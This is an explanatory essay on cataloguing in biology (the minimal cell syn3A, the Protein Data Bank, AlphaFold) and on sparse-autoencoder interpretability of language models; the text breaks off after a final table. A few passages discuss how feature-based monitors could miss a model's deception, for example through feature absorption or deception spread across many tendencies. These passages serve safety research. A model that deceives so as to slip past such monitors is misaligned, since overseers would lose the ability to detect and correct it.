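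A simulation can also reproduce an observation because its makers built that result into it. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* makes this criticism of two earlier spatial models, in which the DNA spread throughout the cell, as it does in real syn3A. The modellers had placed the ribosomes where experiments found them and then fitted the DNA into the remaining space, which made this result almost inevitable. They had also left out the proteins that crowd the cell's interior, and the electric charges of those proteins may be the real reason the DNA spreads.

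### Growth without an explanation

The University of Illinois says its researchers had to account for every gene in the cell. A modeller can do this in a limited sense without knowing what a gene is for. The cell makes RNA and protein from a gene whose function is unknown by the same steps as from any other, so a program can simulate those steps and subtract the energy and materials they use. But the finished protein does nothing in the simulation unless someone assigns it a function.

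A simulated cell that omits an unknown protein can still grow at the right speed, because the measured values used in the model may already include the protein's contribution. Suppose an enzyme in the living cell processes ten molecules a second, but only because an unknown protein clears away a by-product that would otherwise slow it to five. If the modeller enters the measured rate of ten, the simulated cell grows correctly even though the model includes neither the by-product nor the protein. Deleting the protein's gene would slow the real enzyme, but the model would not predict the change.

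Syn3A has 30 essential genes of unclear function. A model that assigned no function to their proteins would wrongly predict that the cell could survive losing any of these genes. It might even predict slightly faster growth, because the cell would no longer spend energy making the protein. Researchers would have to change something and compare the results to find this error, because watching the cell grow normally would never reveal it.

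Wrong predictions can be useful. Karr and colleagues report that experiments guided by their model's predictions identified previously undetected biological functions. For example, when a model wrongly predicts that losing a well-understood gene will be fatal, researchers can look for another gene that does the same job. A wrong prediction about an unexplained essential gene is much less useful, because researchers would learn only that the cell needs the gene, which they already knew from disrupting it.

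## From the Protein Data Bank to AlphaFold: a catalogue that paid off through prediction

The Protein Data Bank has never been close to complete. By 2021 biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, but they knew the sequences of billions. Yet the archive was varied enough to train AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. The archive is the clearest case of a biological catalogue proving useful by making prediction possible, although scientists still disagree about how much AlphaFold explained.

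### From seven structures to 170,000

In the 1960s, scientists who wanted to share a protein structure had to mail boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes. At a meeting in June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host a shared archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The archive opened that October with seven structures, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*.

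The founders of the Protein Data Bank could not have planned for AlphaFold, but some scientists already hoped to predict protein structures. According to *The data universe of structural biology*, people recognised in the 1960s that a collection of known structures could help with this, so the archive's later usefulness for prediction was not entirely accidental.

The archive grew slowly at first, reaching 507 structures by the end of 1990, but ten years later it had 13,589. *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank* attributes this growth to better laboratory methods and the campaign that persuaded journals and funders to require deposition. The archive's centres in the United States, Europe and Japan share one data dictionary and one system for checking new entries, according to *Analysis of impact metrics for the Protein Data Bank*. A programmer can therefore load structures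 from thousands of laboratories without converting each laboratory's files.

AlphaFold 2's developers trained it only on Protein Data Bank structures released by 30 April 2018. *Protein Data Bank* reports that the archive had just over 144,000 entries later that year. Many of them were near-duplicates. People often say the program learned from about 170,000 structures, but that was roughly the archive's size in 2020, the year of its most famous test.

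### The attempt to sample every family

Laboratories usually deposited structures of proteins they already wanted to study, so the archive covered some kinds of protein much better than others. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started the Protein Structure Initiative to sample proteins more systematically. Proteins with a common ancestor form a family and usually have similar shapes, so one structure can serve as a rough model for its relatives. The initiative's main aim in choosing proteins was to cover families with no known structure, according to *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes* (Marsden, Lewis and Orengo, 2007).

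The Protein Structure Initiative produced 1,200 structures in its first five years for $270 million, according to Norvell in *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*. That is about $225,000 each, although much of the money went into developing faster methods. Critics thought small laboratories studying particular proteins would have used the money better.

The initiative also found fewer new shapes than its supporters had hoped. *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty* cites an early suggestion that careful selection could raise the share of new folds or superfamilies (broad groups of related proteins) to about 40 percent. The actual share was 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for laboratories outside such programmes. The shortfall suggested that proteins reuse a limited set of shapes, which was encouraging for anyone who wanted to generalise from the archive.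 Some of it may instead have come from sampling too few branches of the tree of life.

Japan's Protein 3000 project had similar trouble. It beat its target with 3,199 entries and covered 1,192 families, twice as many as the American initiative by the same count. But as *The evolution of structural genomics* points out, many of the proteins had no known function, so biologists could make little use of their structures at first.

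In 2013 the NIH announced that it would wind down the American initiative, which had received about $70 million a year. Jon Lorsch, the official responsible, told Scientific American that he wanted to prioritise research proposed by scientists over programmes designed by the NIH (*Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*).

AlphaFold gives the initiative's supporters a better argument than they had at the time. Structures from unfamiliar protein families should help a network learn rules that apply widely, even if nobody knows what those proteins do. But AlphaFold might have worked nearly as well without the initiative's structures. Retraining it without them would be the best test.

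### How a protein's relatives reveal its shape

AlphaFold 2 starts with a protein's sequence of amino acids, the 20 kinds of building block that make up proteins. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein per row and one position per column. It can also use the known structures of a few related proteins.

The alignment contains clues about which parts of the folded chain touch. Suppose the amino acids at positions 10 and 50 are neighbours in the folded protein, and hold together because one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 10, the two will repel each other, and natural selection will favour a second mutation that reverses the charge at position 50. The alignment of 100 relatives might then look like this:

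| | Position 50 negative | Position 50 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Position 10 positive | 46 | 4 |
| Position 10 negative | 4 | 46 |

If the two positions varied independently, each combination would occur about 25 times. The actual pattern suggests that the positions touch, although they are 40 places apart in the chain.

Two positions can also be correlated without touching. Suppose position 50 touches position 90 as well, and those two also have opposite charges in 92 percent of relatives. Positions 10 and 90 will then have the same charge in about 85 percent of relatives, even if they are far apart and affect each other only through position 50. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that methods which examined one pair at a time could not separate direct from indirect correlations. From about 2010, researchers did much better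 by analysing all the pairs together.

AlphaFold learns to interpret the alignment for itself. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a stack of 48 blocks, called Evoformer blocks, that repeatedly update two tables. One represents the alignment, and the other represents the relationship between every pair of amino acids in the protein. The blocks pass information between the tables and compare pairs in groups of three. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, for example, A can't be more than 9 from C. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

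The last part of the network turns the tables into a three-dimensional structure. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one. This may temporarily break the chain. The network feeds its results back through itself several times. It returns the position of every atom except the hydrogens, with a score for each amino acid that estimates how accurate that part of the prediction is.

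### Blind tests and the 2020 result

In the early 1990s several groups claimed rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but some may have already known the structures they predicted. In 1994 scientists therefore set up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

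The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their correct positions, then average the four percentages. If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

Lupas and colleagues describe a prediction that scores about 20 as largely random and one that scores about 50 as having the right overall arrangement. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best team.

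Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, call the 92.4 score comparable to experiment, although they also say that models scoring above 95 match experimental accuracy. Their more persuasive evidence is a protein from their own laboratory, whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade despite having X-ray data. When one assessor wondered whether the unidentified team was cheating, they entered this protein in the contest because nobody had a solved structure to copy. They then solved the structure easily, using AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point.

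The program also did well outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close match in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å.

### From one prediction to 200 million

Before AlphaFold, experimental structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). DeepMind and its partners soon published predictions for nearly all human proteins. According to *Deep Learning-Driven Protein Structure Prediction and Design* (2025), their public database began with about 360,000 predictions from 21 species and later grew to more than 200 million. That is about 800 predictions for every entry in the Protein Data Bank.

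Other researchers have reproduced the method. *OpenProteinSet* describes training data for OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2. OpenFold scored an average of 73.8 on proteins from the next CASP, against 74.6 for the original. This is good evidence that DeepMind's success didn't depend on secret data, although OpenFold's developers saved money by using the original AlphaFold to generate some of their training examples.

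AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this as important because a protein's function usually depends on what it interacts with. Another program, ESMFold, uses a language model trained on protein sequences and doesn't need an alignment. Its developers have used it to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins from microbes collected in the environment.

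### Why this catalogue paid off

Predicting a protein's structure is an unusually well-defined problem. The input is a string of letters, the output is a set of atomic positions, and most proteins that fold have one main shape. By contrast, DNA alone does not determine a child's height.

Scientists can also check a predicted structure without relying on the program that produced it, because X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy measure structures directly enough to show when a prediction is wrong. CASP made it hard for teams to fool themselves or anyone else. It resembled the proxy tasks that pragmatic interpretability researchers favour, except that the organisers kept the answers hidden. The contest also exposed failures, including a near halt in overall progress from 2002 to 2016.

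AlphaFold needed the archive to be varied, but not to include an example from every protein family. It often predicted a protein's structure accurately when no similar structure was available, so it was more than a way to look up known structures.

AlphaFold also depended on a second catalogue, the billions of protein sequences from genome sequencing. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives. Withholding two large sequence databases lowered its average CASP14 score by 6.1 points. Neither the Protein Data Bank alone nor a better network without the sequences would have produced the same result.

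### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that AlphaFold 2 does not derive a structure from a compact theory of folding. Lupas and colleagues argue that objections about understanding "boil down to semantics", because the problem was to deduce a structure from a sequence. They are right about that version of the problem, but they also list questions that AlphaFold 2 didn't answer, including how a protein reaches its shape and how it moves afterwards.

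*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) tested the first question on 170 proteins. It used the intermediate structures that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produced before their final predictions to predict whether each protein folds in one step or pauses at an intermediate stage. Predictions based on AlphaFold's structures were right about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 66 percent for a simple rule based only on the protein's length.

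This is strong evidence against treating AlphaFold's intermediate structures as the stages a protein passes through as it folds. It is weaker evidence on whether the network has learned any physics. AlphaFold starts with all the amino acids at one point and can break the chain to rearrange it, which a real protein doesn't do, so it could use correct physical rules and still take a route that no protein takes.

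A more practical problem is that proteins move. The enzyme adenylate kinase opens and closes as it works, but AlphaFold accurately predicts only the closed form, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. Some proteins switch between two different folds. AlphaFold 2 has predicted both folds for some of them, but *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes these successes to structures in the network's training data. AlphaFold's own training set was not available, so the researchers checked OpenFold's and found both forms of every protein they studied. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) followed this up with a version of the network trained on fewer structures.

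Mutations are the most direct test of an explanation. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* notes that replacing even a few atoms can ruin a protein. But AlphaFold relies partly on related sequences, and changing one letter leaves that set almost the same, so it may return nearly the same structure even if the real protein would no longer fold. Its training data also contain few such failures, because people deposit structures of proteins that held together well enough to measure. A predicted structure is therefore not enough for a doctor to tell whether a patient's mutation is harmful.

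### Evidence that it learned something like an energy function

A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. A program that could calculate the energy of any shape would still have to search an enormous number of possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggest that AlphaFold has learned to estimate a shape's energy, and needs the sequences of related proteins mainly to find the right shape.

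To test this, they gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence without any related sequences, along with a candidate structure. They scored each candidate by AlphaFold's confidence and by how closely its predicted structure matched the candidate. Across 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the average rank correlation between this score and the candidate's actual quality was 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation was 0.760 for Rosetta, a program that uses an energy function designed by scientists.

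AlphaFold predicted structures poorly when given neither related sequences nor a candidate structure. As Roney and Ovchinnikov expected, it could recognise a good structure but couldn't find one without those inputs. Their method was also better than every rival from CASP14 at choosing among candidate structures for the contest's proteins, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

The experiment shows that AlphaFold does more than read contacts from an alignment. It doesn't show that the network calculates real physical energy, and Roney and Ovchinnikov say they use "energy" more loosely. A network could learn from the statistics of the Protein Data Bank which shapes look like real proteins, without calculating their physical energy. Even if AlphaFold has learned a good energy function, that function is spread across the network's weights, where nobody can simply read it.

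### Interpreting the predictor

Researchers now have to study AlphaFold's network to find out what it has learned about proteins, as they do with models trained on DNA. They have an advantage over people who study language models, because chemists already know a lot about the forces that hold proteins together.

SAEs have provided some labels. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied them to the language model that supplies ESMFold with its input, but left the part that predicts the structure for later work. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applied them to ESMFold's folding trunk, the stack of blocks that processes the language model's output, and classed 91 percent of the table of pairs as geometric. A language model wrote the interpretations, so relying on them means trusting another network.

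In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) studied how a protein's geometry develops across OpenFold's 48 blocks. They trained simple models to estimate the distance between two amino acids from each block, then checked whether the distances among three amino acids could form a triangle. The distances became more accurate overall, but the number of violations rose and fell twice. The researchers suggest that the network alternates between using information from related proteins and correcting the geometry. However, the violations followed similar trends when they shuffled the errors among pairs at similar distances, so the pattern may not reflect deliberate correction.

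In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took a network's activations for a protein containing a hairpin, in which two strands lie side by side, and copied them into the network's run on a protein that formed coils at the same place. Replacing the activations throughout ESMFold's trunk produced the copied shape in about 40 percent of roughly 10,000 attempts, some of which copied coils into hairpins instead. Replacing them in one block at a time revealed two stages. Early blocks pass chemical information such as electric charge from the sequence into the table of pairs, and later blocks use that table to represent distances. OpenFold and a third program, Boltz-1, had the same two stages.

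The researchers also found a direction in the activations that represents charge. When they made the network represent two neighbouring coils as oppositely charged, it often predicted a hairpin instead. Chemists already knew that opposite charges can stabilise hairpins, so the network appears to use a real chemical principle. The researchers could therefore predict how changing the charge would affect the network's output.

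This explains a small part of what the networks do. Lu and colleagues studied stretches of only 12 to 25 amino acids, and larger structures may depend on other mechanisms. The altered structures also had low confidence scores, and the researchers couldn't find sequences that would fold into them, so they had no real protein on which to test the altered predictions.

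## How much of a neural network has been decomposed so far

Nobody has completely decomposed a large language model. Two of the largest attempts, both published in 2024, each covered a single layer of one model. They produced very long lists of parts, but nobody knows how many parts are missing. Researchers have come closer to fully explaining small models that they trained to be easy to understand.

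### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Most of this work uses SAEs. An SAE takes a layer's activations, x, and calculates how active each entry in its dictionary is. It then multiplies each entry's direction by that activity and adds the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

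The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the activities, f, of all the entries. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Each direction has a length of one, so training can't shrink the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions very long. Without a penalty, the SAE could use a large share of its dictionary to describe each activation, and few entries would mean anything on their own. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active entries.

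Neither term measures whether the network uses the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might learn those six features, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square". Suppose the directions for blue and square are perpendicular, each with length 1, and the network represents a blue square by adding them. By Pythagoras, the sum has length √2, or about 1.41.

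| Dictionary | Entries | Active for a blue square | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| Every combination | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the blue square perfectly, but the one with nine entries has the lower penalty. Training will favour it if the dictionary can hold that many entries, even though the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

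A plausible label doesn't show that an SAE feature reflects something the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) cites an experiment with SAEs on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Automatic labelling still produced believable descriptions of their features.

Better evidence comes from changing a feature and observing how the model's output changes. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on computer functions that add numbers. When they set it to five times its normal maximum while the model read code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature roughly as labeled, but it covers only one of millions of features.

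### From 512 neurons to 34 million entries

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with only 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and closely examined one dictionary of 4,096. They argue that its typical feature is interpretable.

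They also looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They chose SAEs partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the network itself couldn't access. They took no position on whether features are real parts of a network or just a convenient description, though they found similar features in different models, which suggested that features aren't peculiar to one model.

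In May 2024 Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token. Reconstructions from the dictionaries accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in that layer's activations.

The figure of 34 million overstates the size of the catalogue. About 65 percent of those entries were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million live entries. The test can't distinguish a useless entry from one that activates very rarely. A genuine feature that activated once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90 percent chance of looking dead.

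The researchers also looked for concepts that the dictionary should have contained. They found features for only about 60 percent of London boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Common chemical elements almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if its frequency was above a threshold slightly lower than once per n tokens, where n was the number of live entries. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries.

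This helps predict what kind of gap to expect. The genome project's gaps were mostly in repetitive DNA, and the concepts missing from these dictionaries are mostly rare ones. But a missing entry doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a dictionary without an entry for New York City could still represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The borough test also depended on having a known list of boroughs, and nobody has a similar list of the unfamiliar concepts that a model might have developed.

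### What GPT-4 loses in the reconstruction

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, about five sixths of the way through the network. Only 7 percent of the entries were dead. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the layer's real activations, GPT-4 predicted the next token about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much computing power.

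The same dictionary scored 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares how much the model's loss (how badly it predicts text) rises with the SAE and with the whole layer set to zero. For example, if the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 with the layer set to zero but only to 2.18 with the SAE, the SAE has avoided 9.82 of the 10 points of increase, or 98.2 percent. But setting a layer to zero practically destroys the model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

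The 10 percent figure is more informative, but it refers to training compute, not to the share of GPT-4 that the dictionary captured. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would still have most of GPT-4's grammar and common knowledge, but it would lack many later improvements, presumably including the rarer and more difficult abilities that would worry a safety inspector. The test also replaced only one layer, and errors from replacing several would probably add up.

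A bigger dictionary would reduce the error, but some may remain however large the dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their measurements much better when it allowed for this remaining error. They suggest that some of the activations may be noise, or may have a structure other than sparse features. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

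### The part left over

The leftover activations don't appear to be simply noise that researchers can ignore. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They could predict about half of the error with a linear formula, a weighted sum of the original activations. They could predict the size of the error even better, and most tokens that small dictionaries reconstructed poorly were also reconstructed poorly by large ones.

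Part of the error therefore has a regular structure that the SAE failed to learn. The part that the linear formula couldn't predict may be a harder problem. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries was held fixed. New SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on this part had larger errors and less interpretable features than those they trained on the predictable part. The unpredictable part also damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it can't be harmless noise.

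These results resemble the genome project's trouble with repetitive DNA, where more reads of the same length would not have closed the gaps. They don't prove that larger dictionaries will always fail, since the researchers had to assume that the trend would continue beyond the sizes they tested.

### Features that change with the dictionary

Leask and colleagues define a canonical set of features as unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the features can't be divided further. They tested for completeness by moving entries from large dictionaries into small ones for the same layer of GPT-2. Some of the new entries improved the reconstruction, so they held information the small dictionary lacked. Others overlapped with entries the small dictionary already had.

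Researchers tested whether features could be broken down further by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The entry for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary can therefore contain both new information and new combinations of old information, and counting its entries doesn't distinguish the two. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

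Another problem is feature absorption, in which an entry fails to activate on some of the cases its label covers. An SAE may have one entry for words that start with L and another for "lion". When the text contains "lion", only the second may activate, because the SAE is trained to use few entries at a time. Someone who monitored the "starts with L" entry would miss the word, although the entry's label looked correct. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, so making a dictionary larger can make some of its entries less reliable. This would be dangerous in a monitor for deception if a more specific entry had absorbed the kind of deception that mattered.

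Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE pointed within about 46 degrees of it, which is close in a space with thousands of dimensions. Only 30 percent of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. They also trained nine SAEs on a smaller model and found that about 35 percent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

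Some of the features found in only one dictionary looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. A researcher with only the second dictionary would not have known that the first feature existed. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, though longer training increased the overlap.

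Gerasimov and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. Most features appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. The model and dictionaries were smaller than the Llama ones, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem has been solved.

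The researchers also found that the unstable features, which tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, mattered less. Unstable features activated less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage.

Sometimes two dictionaries differ because they describe the same thing in different ways. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points around a circle. One SAE could describe every point with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could use arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each arrow would be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so no features would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule. But both sets of arrows cover the same plane, which would be the same in every run.

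Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie in a region that recurs across runs. This region has roughly 60 percent as many effective dimensions as the whole layer, so it is far too large to be a single entry with a short label. Perhaps researchers should list such regions instead of single directions, but they would first have to divide this one up, which the SAEs had failed to do consistently.

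### Labels and practical tests

Nobody can read all the texts that activate 12 million features, so researchers have language models write and check most of the labels. Gao and colleagues describe how such checks can mislead. One feature activated at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an earlier automated method still gave the label "stop" a high score. The label fit every case in which the feature activated, but also many in which it didn't.

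*Scaling Monosemanticity* had Claude 3 Opus rate whether the right concept was present when a feature activated. For strong activations of the features examined, Claude almost always rated it present. It was harder to measure whether a feature activated every time its concept appeared. Anyone inspecting a model for danger needs this second measurement, because a feature that never activates by mistake may still miss most instances of its concept.

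Practical tests avoid some of these arguments. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, in a test that included prompts unlike those used in training. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on a wider range of detection tasks, under difficult conditions, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. Simpler tools also did about as well at spotting bad data and misleading correlations, where SAEs had looked promising. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead researchers warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness on the tasks people care about.

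These are fair tests of SAEs as detectors, but a probe needs labelled examples of the concept, so someone has to know what to look for. An SAE could still be better for finding something nobody suspected, as it was when Anthropic looked for differences between versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if a dictionary contained a clean, reliable feature for harmful intent, that feature should do at least as well as a probe.

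### Building networks with fewer connections

Researchers also need to trace the circuits that connect features, and in ordinary networks these circuits are tangled. Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this by training models in which very few neurons were active at a time. The training removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain why with the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each require a different next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly for A but splits its prediction among three words for the others, which gives an average loss of about 0.8. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

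Leo Gao's team at OpenAI limited the connections instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) described language models trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with similar overall performance.

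The researchers also ran the opposite test, disabling only the circuit, and performance on the task fell severely. The circuit is therefore unlikely to be just one of several routes that can back each other up. Such backups misled biologists who removed one gene at a time.

This work comes closer than any other in interpretability to completely explaining a behaviour, but the behaviours are simple and the models are unusual. The researchers could also make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so the size of an explanation depends on how much error they accept. To extend the work to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. A network with some layers from each still predicted text well. A circuit found in the sparse model might therefore help explain the dense one, though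 researchers would have to check that the dense model does the task in the same way.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) tested whether single weights have meanings in a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. Weights that are zero need no explanation, and together with the explained weights they make up a large share of a sparse model.

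In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. For example, a weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.3 that helps the model close brackets and 0.2 that helps it continue lists. Parameter decomposition aims to separate these contributions by rewriting the weights as a sum of simpler pieces that each do one job. *Individual Parameters* treats finding a suitable set of pieces for dense models as an unsolved problem.

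### Is there a fixed set of units to find?

Finishing a list of features depends on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. It says that a network represents everything it uses as directions in its activations, and that a person can understand each direction by itself. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that networks represent many things this way. Features such as the one for addition are examples, but even a million good examples wouldn't show that networks represent everything this way.

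The claim about meaning is doubtful because concepts have no obvious smallest size. A dictionary could have an entry for dogs, one for each breed, or both, and none of these choices is plainly wrong. Some parts of a computation also have no counterpart in the text. If a network repeats a step five times, it may keep a count that matters only inside that procedure. A label based on the sentences that activate the counter would probably be nonsense, even if the counter were simple.

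The claim that networks represent everything as directions has a different weakness, which is that some causes of a network's behavior may not be represented at all. A chess program, for example, may choose a move because it searched thousands of continuations and that move came out best. The program stores its decision but may not store the reason in any single place. A language model might likewise deceive people through the combined effect of many small tendencies, without any feature that represents deception. Enumerative safety, the plan to certify a model by checking all its features, would miss this kind of deception.

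A defender of the hypothesis could answer that language models may not run such searches within a single pass, and that skilful deception seems to require representing what the other person believes. That is plausible and a good reason to look for features that represent those beliefs, but failing to find one doesn't justify declaring a model safe.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers don't know a model's true features, so they can't easily tell whether a sparse autoencoder has recovered meaningful ones. Biologists know what share of the minimal cell's genes remains unexplained, but nobody can give the equivalent figure for a feature dictionary.

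Researchers could instead call a dictionary complete when a model works as well with the reconstructed activations as with the real ones. On the scale Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, the target could be close to 100 percent of the original training computing power, rather than the 10 percent they measured. But they also note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry at a time. Such a dictionary would meet the target without explaining anything.

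A usable standard would therefore have to limit both the size of the dictionary and its error. It would also have to require that most features reappear in a second run and that their labels correctly predict what happens when someone changes the features. All of these can already be measured on a small scale. However, the acceptable values would be a matter of judgement, and a dictionary that met them would be a good description of the network, but possibly one of several.

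Some researchers think complete description is the wrong goal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues for a theory that covers training, internal representations and performance without trying to describe everything. It compares a full description to a map as large as the world. Such a theory might predict how well a model will learn, but someone inspecting a particular model would still need to know about that model.

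Weights are more promising than features as units for a complete list, because the number of weights is known exactly. In a weight-sparse model, researchers could report what share of the nonzero weights they had explained, and another team could test the explanations by altering some of those weights. The number of weights in a dense model is also known exactly, but most individual weights have no separate explanation.

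## Which obstacles from biology apply to artificial networks

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) he lists six reasons, most of them about access. He can read every weight, record every neuron on as many inputs as he likes, and change any part of the network. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, call AI interpretability "an ideal neuroscience" for much the same reason.

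Access solves some of the problems that biologists had and does little for others.

| Obstacle in biology | Does it hold for a trained network? | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Missing measurements | No, for anyone who has the weights | Nobody can try every input |
| Unknown signs and strengths | Not for single weights | One component can influence another by many routes |
| Variation between individuals | Not between copies, but it does between models | Developers replace models within months |
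| Slow or destructive experiments | No | There are too many combinations to test |
| Redundancy | Yes | Later layers compensate for a removed one |
| Parts without names | Yes | Most parts have no tested explanation |
| No agreed unit of description | Yes, and it may be worse | Single neurons are often poor units |

### Reading and changing a network

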